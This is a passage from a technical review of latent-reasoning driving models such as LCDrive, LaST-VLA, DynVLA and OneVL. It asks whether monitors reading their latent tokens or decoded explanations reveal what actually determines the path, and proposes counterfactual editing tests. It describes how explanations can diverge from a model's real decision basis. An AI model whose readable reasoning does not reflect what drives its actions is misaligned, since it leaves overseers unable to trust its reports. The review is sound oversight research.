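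LCDrive trails text reasoning most in cut-ins, where its error is half a metre larger. The variant given the true future has about half of LCDrive's error there, which suggests that LCDrive is weak at predicting what the other driver will do. If so, even a perfect decoder of the outcome tokens would show a poor forecast of cut-ins, which are the kind of event that monitoring these tokens should reveal.

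Reasoning in text also performs better where signs and lights matter. The encoder's vectors don't include signs or lights, so nothing directly leads the outcome tokens to represent them.

### Faster with fewer tokens

The text model's explanations average 71.8 tokens, and the longest runs to 252. At its default setting, LCDrive generates about 120. The first version of the paper still claimed faster inference, without any timings. The later supplement added some, measured on an RTX A5000, a workstation graphics card:

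| Model | Reasoning tokens | Reasoning time | Full cycle | Distance covered at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0 | 0 s | 1.43 s | 24 m |
| LCDrive-Light | 24 | 0.75 s | 2.19 s | 36 m |
| LCDrive | 42 | 1.39 s | 2.81 s | 47 m |
| Text | 72 | 2.45 s | 3.87 s | 65 m |

On these figures, LCDrive reasons 1.8 times as fast as the text model and finishes the whole cycle 1.4 times as fast. Both models generate about 29 tokens a second, so the speedup comes entirely from LCDrive's shorter reasoning trace.

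But the timed version generates 42 tokens, about a third of the default. The supplement doesn't give the number of rounds and branches for this version. Its formula is 12 tokens per round in each branch, plus a small allowance for special tokens. Without that allowance, the total could be 36 or 48, but not 42. The paper's experiments use five rounds and two branches unless it specifies otherwise, so the accuracy table and the timing table seem to describe different configurations.

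At the measured rate, the default's 120 tokens would take 4.1 seconds, more than 1.5 seconds longer than text. The car would travel about 92 metres before it had a new path. Even if the outcome tokens took no time, the 100 action tokens would take 3.4 seconds.

Tan and colleagues show that shorter traces can be useful when models receive the true future through their outcome tokens. In their tests, a single round in two branches, or 24 tokens, already reduced the error, and most of the further benefit came by the third to fifth round. But they published no accuracy figures for short traces with predicted outcomes, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the faster version loses.

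The text baseline is also unusually wordy. Alpamayo 1.5 reasons in about 16 tokens, which would take a little over half a second at the same rate, less time than LCDrive-Light takes. Tan and colleagues point out that the methods that brought Alpamayo-R1 down to 99 milliseconds in a car would also work for LCDrive. Because these methods would speed up both text and latent reasoning, we still can't tell from them which is faster. Tan and colleagues suggest a vocabulary with fewer action tokens per second of driving as a next step, which would help LCDrive specifically.

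### Paths without reasons

A monitor can decode LCDrive's proposals exactly by looking up each action token's movement in the vocabulary and joining the movements into two candidate paths in metres. This needs no extra network and can't misdescribe the tokens, because the vocabulary defines what each one means.

Software could run the cell check on both candidates, using an occupancy grid from a separate system. If both run into the van, the trace contains no safe option, and the monitor should check the final path more closely. If one brakes and the other keeps its speed, the model may be uncertain about which to do. A developer could also search recorded drives for moments when the final path was far from both candidates.

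These uses are modest because the monitor can already check the final path, which the car will follow, and the proposals don't include a reason. Alpamayo's sentence at least names a cause that someone can compare with the scene.

An unsafe proposal is also ambiguous. Considering a dangerous action and then rejecting it is good reasoning, but an alarm triggered by every proposal that would cause a collision would flag it as a fault. The information needed to tell a considered rejection from a near miss is in the outcome tokens.

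Those tokens have no decoder. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that the model doesn't yet support in-car displays. Researchers could train probes on the tokens, for example to detect whether they encode a vehicle in the car's lane. But with only two vectors for up to 64 road users, the tokens may not retain details of a distant pedestrian.

The paper's illustrations explain the method well, but they don't show that the outcome tokens are readable. They show proposed paths alongside the positions of surrounding vehicles at each step. Tan and colleagues made them using the variant with the true future, so the vehicle positions come from the recording and can't show what LCDrive predicted the van would do. They also chose the branch closest to the final path in each scene.

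### Close to the proposals

Tan and colleagues also measured how the proposals relate to the final path, again using the variant with the true future. The four distances below are averages over the first five seconds.

| Distance | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two proposals | 0.412 m | 0.353 m |
| From the final path to the nearer proposal | 0.614 m | 0.581 m |
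| From the proposals to the human path | 0.976 m | 0.961 m |
| From the final path to the human path | 0.784 m | 0.749 m |

The LCDrive paper concludes that the model uses its proposals by picking the more promising one and refining it, and that reinforcement learning strengthens the connection between the proposals and the final path. The final path is more accurate than the proposals, so the model doesn't just copy them. But the analysis never checks whether the proposal nearer to the final path was the better one.

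The first two rows are also hard to reconcile with a choice between two options, because the final path is further from the nearer proposal than the proposals are from each other. After reinforcement learning, the distance to the nearer proposal fell by 5% and the distance between the proposals fell by 14%, so the final path became further from the proposals relative to the distance between them.

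All four distances shrank. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs less varied, and this model's reward also pulled its final paths toward the human path. Either effect could bring proposals and final paths closer together without making one depend more on the other.

The more serious problem, as with NVIDIA's consistency score for Alpamayo-R1, is that the proposals and the final path can agree because they share a cause. The same network generates both from the same images, using the same vocabulary, so they would probably be close even if the proposals had no effect on the path. A useful baseline would be the distance between the proposals and the path of a model that doesn't receive them. Without one, we can't tell whether 0.581 metres is unusually close.

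The final path can also depend on the reasoning without being close to either proposal. Suppose both proposals keep the car's speed, the outcome tokens represent a collision with the van, and those tokens cause the model to brake. The final path would be many metres from both proposals, even though the reasoning worked as its designers intended. A measure based on closeness would score this case poorly.

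The accuracy results are better evidence of dependence. The variant given the true future did better than the one given only past positions, and the gap was largest in cut-ins after reinforcement learning (1.220 metres against 2.076). Some of that gap could come from the extra training, but a gain this large suggests that the final path draws on the outcome tokens, since the images don't contain the future.

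This may not carry over to LCDrive as it would run in a car. Its predicted outcome tokens contain only what the network could work out from its inputs, so the network can get the same information for the final path without them. Tan and colleagues describe LCDrive as robust to errors in those predictions, but a model that mostly ignored the predictions would look equally robust.

An editing test, like the one for Alpamayo's text, could settle the matter. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* calculates the effect of an edit by subtracting that of a harmless rewording:

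effect = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after a paraphrase, original path)

Across four driving VLAs, changing the meaning of the text moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did. Nobody seems to have published such a test for LCDrive, but its design makes one fairly easy. A researcher could replace both proposals with ones that steer right and then, as a control, with fresh samples of the original manoeuvre.

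The outcome tokens can also be edited. They have no decoder, but the encoder can turn a list of vehicles into vectors. For the first edit, the researcher would encode a list in which the van stays in its lane, and replace the predicted vectors with the result. For the harmless edit, the van would still cut in, but a parked car far behind would move by a few centimetres. If the self-driving car brakes just as hard after the first edit, the predicted cut-in was not the reason for braking. Both edits have to go through the encoder because reinforcement learning may have changed the model's own vectors so much that any encoder output would be unusual input for the model.

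The test would be worth repeating with the camera images removed. In *CausalDriveBench*, a model called OpenREAD responded slightly to its written reasoning, but only after the researchers removed the images. LCDrive might likewise be able to use its trial actions but rarely need them. A monitor that reads those actions would then be least informative in ordinary driving, when the cameras work well.

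## LaST-VLA and DynVLA: latent reasoning trained on geometry and motion

LCDrive learned its outcome tokens from the recorded positions of other vehicles. Two models from March 2026 use richer targets for their latent steps. LaST-VLA (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns to reproduce the internal features of two large vision networks. DynVLA (Shang and colleagues, 2026) compresses each second of change in the scene into eight codes, and a decoder can redraw the road from them.

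### Targets from two vision networks

LaST-VLA comes from Xiaomi, Tsinghua University and the University of Macau. It builds on InternVL3, an open vision-language model, in versions with two and eight billion parameters. Its input is one front-camera image, a navigation instruction and the car's own motion. The model generates 48 latent vectors before it writes the path as coordinates. Thirty-six are for motion, in groups of twelve for the short, medium and long term, and the other twelve are for three-dimensional geometry.

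The targets for the motion vectors come from Cosmos, a world model that predicts video. Those for the geometry vectors come from VGGT, a network that recovers three-dimensional structure from images. Small networks called adapters turn LaST-VLA's latents into predicted features, and training penalizes the distance between these and the real ones:

L = λ_action × L_CE + λ_WM × ‖p_dyn − F_Cosmos‖² + λ_3D × ‖p_geo − F_VGGT‖²

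L_CE is the cross-entropy of the path tokens, p_dyn and p_geo are the adapters' outputs, and each F is a set of target features. The last two terms are the feature alignment. Cosmos and VGGT are used only in training, so they add no computation in the car.

A close match doesn't prove that the latents hold the geometry, because the adapters also receive the image. Luo and colleagues hide random parts of the image during training so that an adapter can't rely on pixels alone, but it still sees the rest. Using the adapters to read the latents would first require checking how well the adapters do with the latents blanked out. It would also require another decoder to produce pictures, since the adapters output features.

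Rich training targets can also make latents harder to interpret. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that latents like LaST-VLA's can retain background and appearance without making explicit which vehicle mattered to the decision.

### A bottleneck that lasts for one phase

Luo and colleagues split the supervised training into two phases and reverse the weights between them.

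| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the path | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Weight on each alignment term | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Path tokens have access to the image | No | Yes |
| Training scenes | 24,000 difficult ones | 85,000 |

In a language model, each token draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and a mask can block chosen connections. In phase one, a mask stops the path tokens from drawing on the image tokens, so information about the road is supposed to reach them only through the latents. The mask also stops the motion and geometry latents from drawing on each other.

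*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) had already used this two-step approach for answering questions about images, because a model with direct access to the image may learn to ignore its latents. It also blocked the question's words from accessing the image, so that no visual information could leak through them. Luo and colleagues describe no such block. In their published examples, the text comes after the image, so the instruction tokens could pick up visual information and pass it to the path tokens.

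A leak of this kind can be large. In *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, Park, Jung and Kang (2026) discarded everything except the question tokens from an ordinary vision-language model's internal state partway through its layers. The model still answered 75.4% of questions correctly, compared with 75.9% when it also kept the image tokens.

The bottleneck also applies only while the driving objective has a hundredth of the weight of each alignment term. In phase two, when driving becomes the main objective, the path tokens regain access to the image. They keep this access in the finished model, so the latents are no longer the only route from the camera to the path.

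This changes how to interpret a monitor that reads only the latents. Suppose the monitor decodes them and finds no sign of the van drifting toward the lane line. With the phase-one mask in place, the planner would probably have no information about the van either, so an alarm would be justified. In the finished model, the planner may detect the van from the image and brake anyway. In the opposite and more dangerous case, the latents represent the van correctly, so the monitor raises no alarm, but the planner relies on the image, misjudges the gap and keeps its speed.

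A developer could test whether the latents explain the driving by restoring the mask used in phase one. The model would generate two paths from the same latents, one with access to the image and one without. If the paths nearly always agreed, the latents would be enough to explain the driving, and a large difference in a particular scene would be a reason for the monitor not to trust them in that scene. Poor masked paths would be harder to interpret, since the model may just have become worse at driving without the image after phase one. Luo and colleagues don't report such a test.

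Luo and colleagues compare training with and without the special masks. The final PDMS was 91.3 with them and 90.4 without, a gain of 0.9 (the paper's text gives it as 2.0). They take this gain as proof that the mask makes the planner rely on its latents, but a model can drive better after a stage of training without relying on what that stage taught it to produce when it drives.

### Where the 91.3 comes from

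A reinforcement learning stage follows, and its reward is mostly the benchmark's own score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress along the route, TTC for time to collision, and C for comfort. A zero for either of the first two reduces the whole score to zero. The results for the eight-billion-parameter model separate the effect of the latents from that of this stage:

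| Reasoning | PDMS before reinforcement learning | PDMS after |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.9 | 87.2 |
| Motion latents | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Geometry latents | 86.4 | 91.0 |
| Both kinds of latents | 87.3 | 91.3 |

Reinforcement learning alone added 3.3 points to the text model's score, and switching to supervised latents alone added 3.4. Doing both added 7.4. After reinforcement learning, a model with only geometry latents or only motion latents scores within 0.4 points of the full model. Adding the motion forecast to the geometry latents therefore makes little difference to the score, although the forecast would be the most useful part to monitor.

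This stage did not make collisions rarer either, as the full model's collision component was 98.7 before and after it. The improvement came from higher scores for staying in the drivable area (95.4 to 97.9) and for progress (80.5 to 86.8).

On NAVSIM v2, which adds checks such as traffic-light compliance and driving direction, LaST-VLA scored 87.1 on the extended version of the metric, EPDMS. Luo and colleagues report this score only for the model after reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell how much that stage contributed.

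Reinforcement learning may also have changed what the latents mean. Luo and colleagues freeze the adapters during this stage and describe the latent reasoning as stable guidance. The latents can still change, however, because the language model that generates them keeps learning and the published objective has no alignment term. A penalty for drifting from the earlier model limits the change, but the paper reports no measure of alignment afterwards.

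The paper lists slow inference among the problems LaST-VLA addresses but, as Guo and Su point out, reports no inference times. If the model generates its 48 latents one by one, as Luo and colleagues describe, they would take 0.72 seconds at the 15 milliseconds per token assumed earlier, and the car would travel 12 metres in that time. A typical Alpamayo sentence needs a third as many steps.

### Latents without targets

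Luo and colleagues also trained a version whose latents had no targets. All four scores below are from after reinforcement learning.

| Reasoning | PDMS |
|---|---|
| None | 86.0 |
| Text | 87.2 |
| Latents without targets | 89.8 |
| Latents with targets | 91.3 |

LaST-VLA scored 4.1 points higher than text reasoning. Latents that weren't trained to represent anything in particular accounted for 2.6 of those points, and they may help simply by giving the model more steps of computation. Training the latents on physical targets added the other 1.5 points.

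Even that part may not all come from geometry. In another test, with geometry latents only, Luo and colleagues took the targets from different layers of VGGT. The last layer gave a PDMS of 91.0, and the two earliest layers they tried gave 90.4 and 90.3, although they think early layers mostly encode visual texture. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from having some stable target.

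The paper warns that unsupervised latents make a model prone to collapse. As evidence, it shows that the score keeps swinging during reinforcement learning when the latents have no targets, but settles when they do. This instability is a real drawback, though the unstable version still ended up well ahead of text reasoning. Guo and Su also write that the latents "degenerate into trivial representations", but the experiment can't support that because it measured driving scores, not the contents of the latents.

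Researchers have seen the contents of latents collapse in models that answer questions about images. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that latents grow more alike as reasoning continues. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, found that several models generate very similar latents for different images. Those models had trained with feature targets, so targets alone don't prevent this kind of collapse. Comparing LaST-VLA's latents for an empty road with those for a cut-in would be an easy way to check for it. If they were almost identical, a decoder could recover little information from them.

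### DynVLA: two seconds of road in sixteen codes

DynVLA's latent steps are discrete. An encoder takes two camera frames one second apart and represents the change between them with eight codes, four for the car's own motion and four for everything else. Each code is one of 64 learned patterns, so it takes six bits. Two seconds of predicted change therefore take 16 codes, or 12 bytes, compared with the 672 bytes estimated earlier for FSDrive's single frame.

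Reconstruction keeps the codes tied to the scene. One decoder predicts the next camera image from the current one and the codes, and another does the same for a BEV map. A small network must also recover the car's actual motion from the first four codes. Without that constraint, the codes might not distinguish the car moving forward from the vehicle ahead moving backward.

Shang and colleagues also observed and measured a collapse. When they stopped separating the car's motion from everything else, the encoder used only a few of the available codes. They explain that the decoder can copy most of the next image from the current one, so the codes need to carry little information. Driving with the collapsed codes gave a PDMS of 85.8, barely above the 85.6 of a model without reasoning.

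While driving, the language model predicts the 16 codes one after another and then generates the path. Shang and colleagues timed several kinds of reasoning in the same model, before any reinforcement learning:

| Generated before the path | Time per plan | Distance covered at 60 km/h | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 s | 3 m | 85.6 |
| Description of the scene | 3.04 s | 51 m | 85.3 |
| Name of the manoeuvre | 0.43 s | 7 m | 86.0 |
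| Future camera image | 2.29 s | 38 m | 86.3 |
| 16 codes | 0.37 s | 6 m | 87.2 |

Reasoning in the codes is eight times as fast as writing a long description, but only slightly faster than naming the manoeuvre in a short text that a person can read. The codes score 1.2 PDMS points higher than the short text.

Reinforcement learning widened the gap between codes and no reasoning from 1.6 points to 3.0, with final scores of 91.7 and 88.7. As with LaST-VLA, the gain came from staying on the road and making progress, and the collision component was 98.6 with or without codes. There is no text version after reinforcement learning to compare them with. DynVLA scored 91.0 when built on a different base model, so its lead of 0.4 over LaST-VLA doesn't show that codes are better than continuous vectors. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, DynVLA completed 72.7% of routes, compared with 67.3%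 for the best earlier models that use only ordinary sensor input.

### Decoding the codes and changing them

The codes can be decoded at run time with the decoders that Shang and colleagues use to draw the futures DynVLA predicted in several test scenes. In one scene, the decoded image shows the car ahead stopping, and the planned path stops too.

A monitor shouldn't take a sharp image as evidence of a detailed forecast, because the decoder starts from the current frame and mostly copies the buildings, lane lines and parked cars. The BEV decoder also needs a current map, which the dataset supplied in these experiments but a car would have to estimate. To draw the scene two seconds ahead, the decoder would have to start from its own image of the scene at one second, since the real frame doesn't exist yet. Forecasting further wouldn't help the driving either, since with three seconds of codes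 the PDMS fell to 86.7 and the delay rose to 0.49 seconds.

Discrete codes have one advantage over LaST-VLA's vectors because the model assigns a probability to every possible value of each code. A monitor could treat nearly even probabilities as a sign of uncertainty. It could also sample several code sequences to get different futures, such as one in which the van cuts in and another in which it stays in its lane. Shang and colleagues don't report trying either method.

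They did alter the codes in a limited way, by taking codes from one scene, inserting them into another and decoding the result. The first four codes transferred the car's own motion, and the other four transferred the movements of surrounding vehicles. This is good evidence about what the codes mean, because the same code had a similar effect in a different scene.

However, that experiment produced a picture, so it shows how the decoder responds to a changed code but not how the planner, a separate network, would respond. The editing test suggested for LCDrive would work here too. In a scene where the car ahead is about to stop, a researcher could replace the last four codes of each second with codes for a car that keeps driving, then let DynVLA generate the path from the edited codes.

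The published failures fit the idea that the plan follows the codes. In two scenes, DynVLA wrongly predicted that the vehicle ahead would keep moving, and it planned to follow. In another, heavy rain blurred the camera image, the predicted future was unclear, and the plan was unsafe. Shang and colleagues conclude that errors in the codes spread to the plan. A misreading of the image could also have caused the bad forecast and the bad plan separately. Even then, the forecast would be a useful warning, like a misread sign in a text trace. These are a few selected scenes, and nobody has counted how often the forecast and the plan go wrong together.

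### LECDrive: latents that have to draw the scene

*Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026), a paper from Xiaomi and two universities, introduces LECDrive, which gives clearer evidence of what its latents contain. The latents are trained on three kinds of targets: general visual features, a depth map, and a segmentation map that marks vehicles, pedestrians, signs, traffic lights, road markings and road edges. Unlike LaST-VLA's adapters, the networks that produce these maps receive only the latents and not the image, so a correct depth map means that the latents contain depth information.

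The maps are coarse because each camera view gets only eight latents per target, in two rows of four, and each latent covers an eighth of the picture. The paper reports a gap between these maps and those of the specialist networks that supplied the targets. The maps can also mark a traffic light without showing its colour, and they show only the present.

LECDrive adds its 72 latents to the input instead of generating them, so the chip can process them all in parallel. Adding them increases the time per plan from 0.80 to 0.85 seconds. The developers discard the drawing networks after training, but a carmaker could keep them and run them alongside the planner.

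With this supervision, the PDMS rose from 86.0 to 89.2 without any reinforcement learning. When the model also used a better path representation, the same supervision added only 1.3 points, for a total of 89.8. The two papers can't have calculated EPDMS in the same way, because DiffusionDrive, an older model that appears in both comparisons, has 84.5 in one and 88.3 in the other. The model's EPDMS of 89.4 therefore can't be compared directly with LaST-VLA's 87.1.

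LECDrive never masks the image from the path tokens, and the paper doesn't test whether changing the latents changes the path.

### Informative latents that a model ignores

When latents are trained on physical targets, a decoder can recover geometry and motion from them. DynVLA's transferred codes and LECDrive's maps show this directly. LaST-VLA's evidence is indirect. Versions trained to answer questions about road scenes identified which way a vehicle was facing 70.2% of the time, compared with 45.2% for text reasoning, but they could use the image as well as the latents.

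None of this shows that the planner uses the information a decoder can recover. Researchers have tested this in image question answering and found that models often don't use such information. Viveiros and colleagues examined four models trained to make their latents match features of a relevant part of the image. They replaced the latents with zeros, noise or features of an unrelated picture, or left them out. For every model and benchmark, at least one of these changes left accuracy within two percentage points of normal. Supplying the correct features hardly improved accuracy.

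Their explanation is that the latents only repeated information already in the image. When they trained a model on images with the crucial region hidden, so that only the latents contained it, accuracy was 75% with the correct latents and 59% with noise in their place. LaST-VLA falls between these cases. Its planner receives the whole image, but depth and motion are harder to extract from an image than a cropped region is, so it could benefit more from using its latents than those four models could.

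Park and colleagues blocked every route from the image to the answer except the latents, during both training and use. The existing model UniVLR fell from 82.7% to 37.7% on a test of fine visual detail, even after retraining under this restriction. A model they designed for the restriction scored 81.2%, slightly above the 79.6% of the ordinary model it was built from. If the same design worked for driving, a car could keep the phase-one mask in place while driving, and a monitor reading the latents would have access to all the scene information the planner received.

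## OneVL: latent reasoning with decoders for text and images

A monitor that reads latents needs a way to turn them into words or pictures. *OneVL* (2026) introduced a driving model from Xiaomi trained with two auxiliary decoders, networks that do this. One writes an explanation based on the model's latents, and the other predicts the front camera's view half a second and one second later. Xiaomi removes both when the car drives, so reading the latents requires running the decoders separately.

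### Six latents written as 55 tokens

OneVL builds on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model with four billion parameters. Its input is one front-camera image, a navigation command, and the car's speed, acceleration and recent positions. Four visual latents and two language latents come between this input and the path.

Published descriptions of Xiaomi's *OneVL* give different numbers of latents. The project page lists 35 visual and 20 language latents, while the NVIDIA survey by Tang and colleagues lists four and two. The *OneVL* paper explains both pairs of numbers. Adding new symbols to the vocabulary made the model worse, so the developers wrote the latents with existing tokens, using 35 tokens for the four visual latents and 20 for the two language latents. According to the paper's equations, the decoders receive four visual and two language vectors. The path tokens can draw on all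 55 positions, so some of the information used for the path may never reach a decoder.

The 55 tokens are identical in every scene, and only the internal state that the model computes at each position changes with the image and the other inputs. The tokens are fixed in advance, so OneVL can process them during prefill, as LECDrive does with its latents, and they add almost no delay. The model then generates the path's coordinates one token at a time.

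### Training in stages

Each decoder is about as large as the driving model itself. It receives its own latents and the features of the current camera image. The training objective adds three cross-entropy terms:

L = L_path + 1.0 × L_text + 0.1 × L_frames

L_path is the loss on the path and latent tokens, L_text is the loss on the reference explanation, and L_frames is the loss on the image codes of the two future frames. L_frames has a low weight because the frames are harder to predict, so their loss would otherwise dominate training.

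The visual decoder first learns on its own to predict future frames from the current image, without any latents. Three stages follow:

| Stage | What learns | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driving model | 2 |
| 1 | Both decoders, with the driving model frozen | 1 |
| 2 | All three networks together | 5 |

The last stage also trains the driving model on errors in the decoded text and frames, which pushes its latents toward content that the decoders can use. When Xiaomi skipped the earlier stages and trained everything together, PDMS fell from 88.84 to 67.13, and the decoded frames were unrelated to the scene.

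### A small lead over written reasoning

The NAVSIM results compare OneVL with versions of the same base model that reason in text or not at all:

| Model | PDMS | Time per plan | Distance covered at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 87.47 | 4.49 s | 75 m |
| Text | 88.29 | 6.58 s | 110 m |
| OneVL | 88.84 | 4.46 s | 74 m |
| OneVL trained without the language decoder | 88.53 | Not reported | |
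| OneVL trained without the visual decoder | 87.97 | Not reported | |
| OneVL with direct path output | 86.83 | 0.24 s | 4 m |

Xiaomi presents OneVL as the first latent method to outperform written reasoning, although LaST-VLA and DynVLA had already done so in their own comparisons. OneVL's lead is 0.55 points, some of which may come from extra training. Its driving model went through the data seven times, while the models that reasoned in text or not at all went through it twice.

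Removing the language decoder lowered the score by 0.31 points, and removing the visual decoder lowered it by 0.87. Without the visual decoder, OneVL scored lower than the model that reasons in text. Predicting frames therefore seems to be the more useful training task, as Xiaomi argues. But there is no staged version with latents and neither decoder, so the benefit of the extra positions and extra training is unknown. In LaST-VLA's tests, latents without any targets accounted for more than half of the lead over text.

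For monitoring, the smaller number matters more, because the language decoder provides the explanation that people would read.

Written reasoning helped more on ROADWork, a set of construction-zone scenes in which the error is measured in pixels on the camera image. The average error was 15.98 pixels without reasoning, 13.18 with text and 12.49 with OneVL, so text alone gave four fifths of OneVL's improvement. But the written explanations, which list cones, barriers and parked vehicles at length, raised the time per plan from 4.74 to 10.74 seconds, while OneVL took 4.71 seconds.

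OneVL saves much less time when the text it replaces is short. Xiaomi also tested on NVIDIA driving clips, using one-sentence explanations that it generated with the released Alpamayo-R1 model. Reasoning in text took 3.51 seconds per plan, and OneVL took 3.23. OneVL was also more accurate, with an ADE of 2.62 metres compared with 2.99.

These models are all too slow for a moving car because they write out the path as text. Xiaomi therefore tried a version in which a small network converts the state of the last latent directly into a path. This version takes 0.24 seconds but scores 86.83, 0.64 points below the model that doesn't reason. Xiaomi didn't add the small network to that model, so the results don't show whether the latents help at this speed.

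### Reading the latents after the drive

The results tables in *OneVL* list the model's interpretability as "Vision + Language", but the timings are for the model without its decoders. The paper describes the explanations as optional output for debugging and safety audits, which could be enough for a developer or crash investigator.

The car could save the latents with each plan. Six vectors of 2,560 numbers each take about 31 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Even the version that produces four plans a second would produce less than half a gigabyte of latents an hour. The decoders also need the camera image, which an investigator would want anyway.

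The car doesn't have to save the latents. They depend only on the model and its inputs, with no random sampling, so rerunning the same model on the saved inputs would reproduce them apart from small rounding differences. Saving them is still useful in case the carmaker later updates the model or its software.

Running the decoders while the car drives would increase the memory needed for the weights alone from 8 gigabytes to about 24. Xiaomi reports that keeping all three networks loaded during training roughly triples the memory needed.

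The text decoder could run on a second chip as soon as the latents are ready. Text reasoning added 2.1 seconds per plan on NAVSIM, and a decoder of the same size would probably take about as long to generate a similar explanation. The explanation would be finished while the slow version of OneVL was still generating its path. With the fast version, it would arrive about two seconds after the path, when the car would already have travelled 35 metres.

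Decoded frames would arrive long after the moments they predict. A command in the model card for Xiaomi's *OneVL* allows up to 2,560 image codes. At 15 milliseconds each, even 1,000 codes would take 15 seconds, but the frames show the road at most one second ahead.

A monitor could get an answer faster by scoring fixed phrases instead of generating text. The NAVSIM explanations end with a decision such as "maintain speed and keep lane". The language decoder could process each possible decision in one parallel pass, and the monitor could then compare their probabilities and flag plans whose path conflicts with the most probable decision. This check would cover only the decision, not the reasons for it.

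### Where the decoded words come from

Xiaomi tested the decoded text on 500 NAVSIM scenes. The driving decision in the text exactly matched the annotation in 71.0% of them, compared with 73.2% for the model that reasons in text. The model card's claim that OneVL recovers 97% of the quality of written reasoning is based on an average of this result and two measures of overall similarity.

These measures compare the decoded text with an annotation, so they don't show whether the text describes OneVL's own plan. Suppose the annotation is "maintain speed" and the decoded text is "decelerate". The decoder may have decoded the latents incorrectly, or it may have correctly decoded a plan to slow down. Comparing the decoded decision with the path OneVL produced would help show which happened.

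The decoder also receives the camera image. A network with four billion parameters can describe a road scene from an image alone, so a correct sentence about a van doesn't prove that the latents encode the van. LECDrive's drawing networks, which *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* describes, avoid this problem because they receive only latents. A useful baseline for OneVL would be the quality of the text when the latents are blank or come from another scene.

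Some of the text probably depends on the latents. The text decoder doesn't receive the navigation command or the car's speed, so when it writes "turn left" at a junction where several directions are possible, the direction most likely came through the latents. The evidence that the predicted frames depend on the latents is weaker, because the visual decoder had already learned to generate plausible future frames before it received any latents.

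Even if every word of the decoded text came from the latents, the path might not depend on them, because the path tokens also have full access to the image, as in the finished version of LaST-VLA. Xiaomi nevertheless describes the latents as an information bottleneck.

Another gap in the design is that the decoded text and the path depend on related states but not on the same vectors. The decoders read the driving model's last-layer output at the latent positions. The path tokens never receive that output and instead use results cached inside each layer, which come from earlier steps of the same computation. The fast version is better in this respect because it computes the path from a last-layer vector that the language decoder should also receive.

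So if the decoder gives a van on the left as the reason for braking, OneVL may have braked for the van or for something else. If it was something else, the decoder's mention of the van could have come from the image or from a part of the latents that didn't affect the path.

### Swapping the latents

To find out which case applies, a researcher would have to change the latents of a finished model. In its ablations, Xiaomi instead trained a new model without one component each time. Xiaomi has released the model's weights, inference code and visual decoder, so outsiders could run the test.

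The researcher would run OneVL on the original scene and on a copy with the van edited out. In the original scene's run, they would then replace everything cached at the 55 latent positions, along with the vectors for the decoders, with the values from the edited copy. The path tokens and decoders would still draw on the original image, which shows the van. Replacing only the vectors for the decoders would not be enough, because that could change the text but never the path in the slow version. As a control, the researcher would repeat the swap with a copy in which only a cloud had changed.

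If the decoded text no longer mentions the van but the car brakes just as hard, the text describes information that the path didn't depend on. If neither changes, the decoder was probably describing the image. If the text no longer mentions the van and the car also stops braking, while the cloud has no effect, that would be good evidence that the explanation and the path depend on the same information.

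A decoder at least makes such a comparison possible. *Latent-WAM* (2026) describes a planner trained with a network that predicts future latent states. The planner drives without that network, so it produces no forecast to decode. The planner's encoder may have learned to anticipate motion, but a monitor would have to train new probes to find out.

### RT-VLA: comments after a failure

Explanations can also come from a separate branch that has no role in driving. *RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University model that learned from SimLingo, a larger driving VLA. The driving branch produces a path in 34 milliseconds on an A100 data-centre chip, and the system saves the camera frames. After a failure, a developer passes the preceding frames to a language branch, which writes comments on them.

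RT-VLA takes 196 milliseconds per frame with its language branch on, compared with 1,544 for SimLingo. Its headline speedup of 44.8 times compares RT-VLA driving without language to SimLingo with language. A version of SimLingo without language takes 41 milliseconds, so the speedup for driving alone is only about 1.2 times.

In closed-loop simulation on 220 routes, RT-VLA scored 85.19 for driving, SimLingo 85.07, and SimLingo without language 85.94. A language model graded the comments against reference comments and gave RT-VLA 50.9 and SimLingo 51.8. By this measure, the small RT-VLA comments almost as well as its teacher, SimLingo, but the grades are little evidence of whether either model gives the real reasons for its driving.

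Huang and colleagues show comments on three failures. In one, the car left its route, and the comments suggest that it was following a black car and missed the fork. In another, it stopped for a red light but then turned while the light was still red. In the third, it slowed behind another vehicle but still hit it. Comments like these could help a developer find the relevant moments in a long recording.

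The language branch's comments are weak evidence of what caused the driving branch's path. The language branch learned from reference comments and from SimLingo while the driving branch was frozen. That training didn't reward it for identifying those causes, and Huang and colleagues don't test whether it can.

A developer can test whether the comment is right by removing the black car from the saved frames and running the driving branch again. If the planned path still misses the turn, following that car wasn't the main reason. At 34 milliseconds a run, the developer could test many edits in a few seconds.

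### XCoT-VLA: two to six named actions

*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from XPeng, describes a model whose reasoning is short enough to generate while driving and readable without a decoder. Before each path, the model generates two to six tokens from a fixed vocabulary of named actions. For the van, these might be LANE_KEEPING, DECELERATE and HAZARD_YIELD. The main manoeuvre comes first, then changes of speed, then rules or hazards, so the same decision is always written the same way.

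A monitor can look up these tokens in a table. It can compare RED_LIGHT_HOLD with a separate traffic-light detector, or check that the path slows down after DECELERATE. The tokens are less informative about causes. Alpamayo's sentence would name the hazard, but HAZARD_YIELD doesn't, so a reader can't tell whether the car is yielding to the van or to a pedestrian.

XPeng compared four kinds of reasoning on its own recordings. The figures are average errors over six seconds, sideways and along the road.

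| Reasoning | General driving | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.261 m, 1.645 m | 0.594 m, 1.822 m |
| Long text | 0.280 m, 1.438 m | 0.359 m, 1.622 m |
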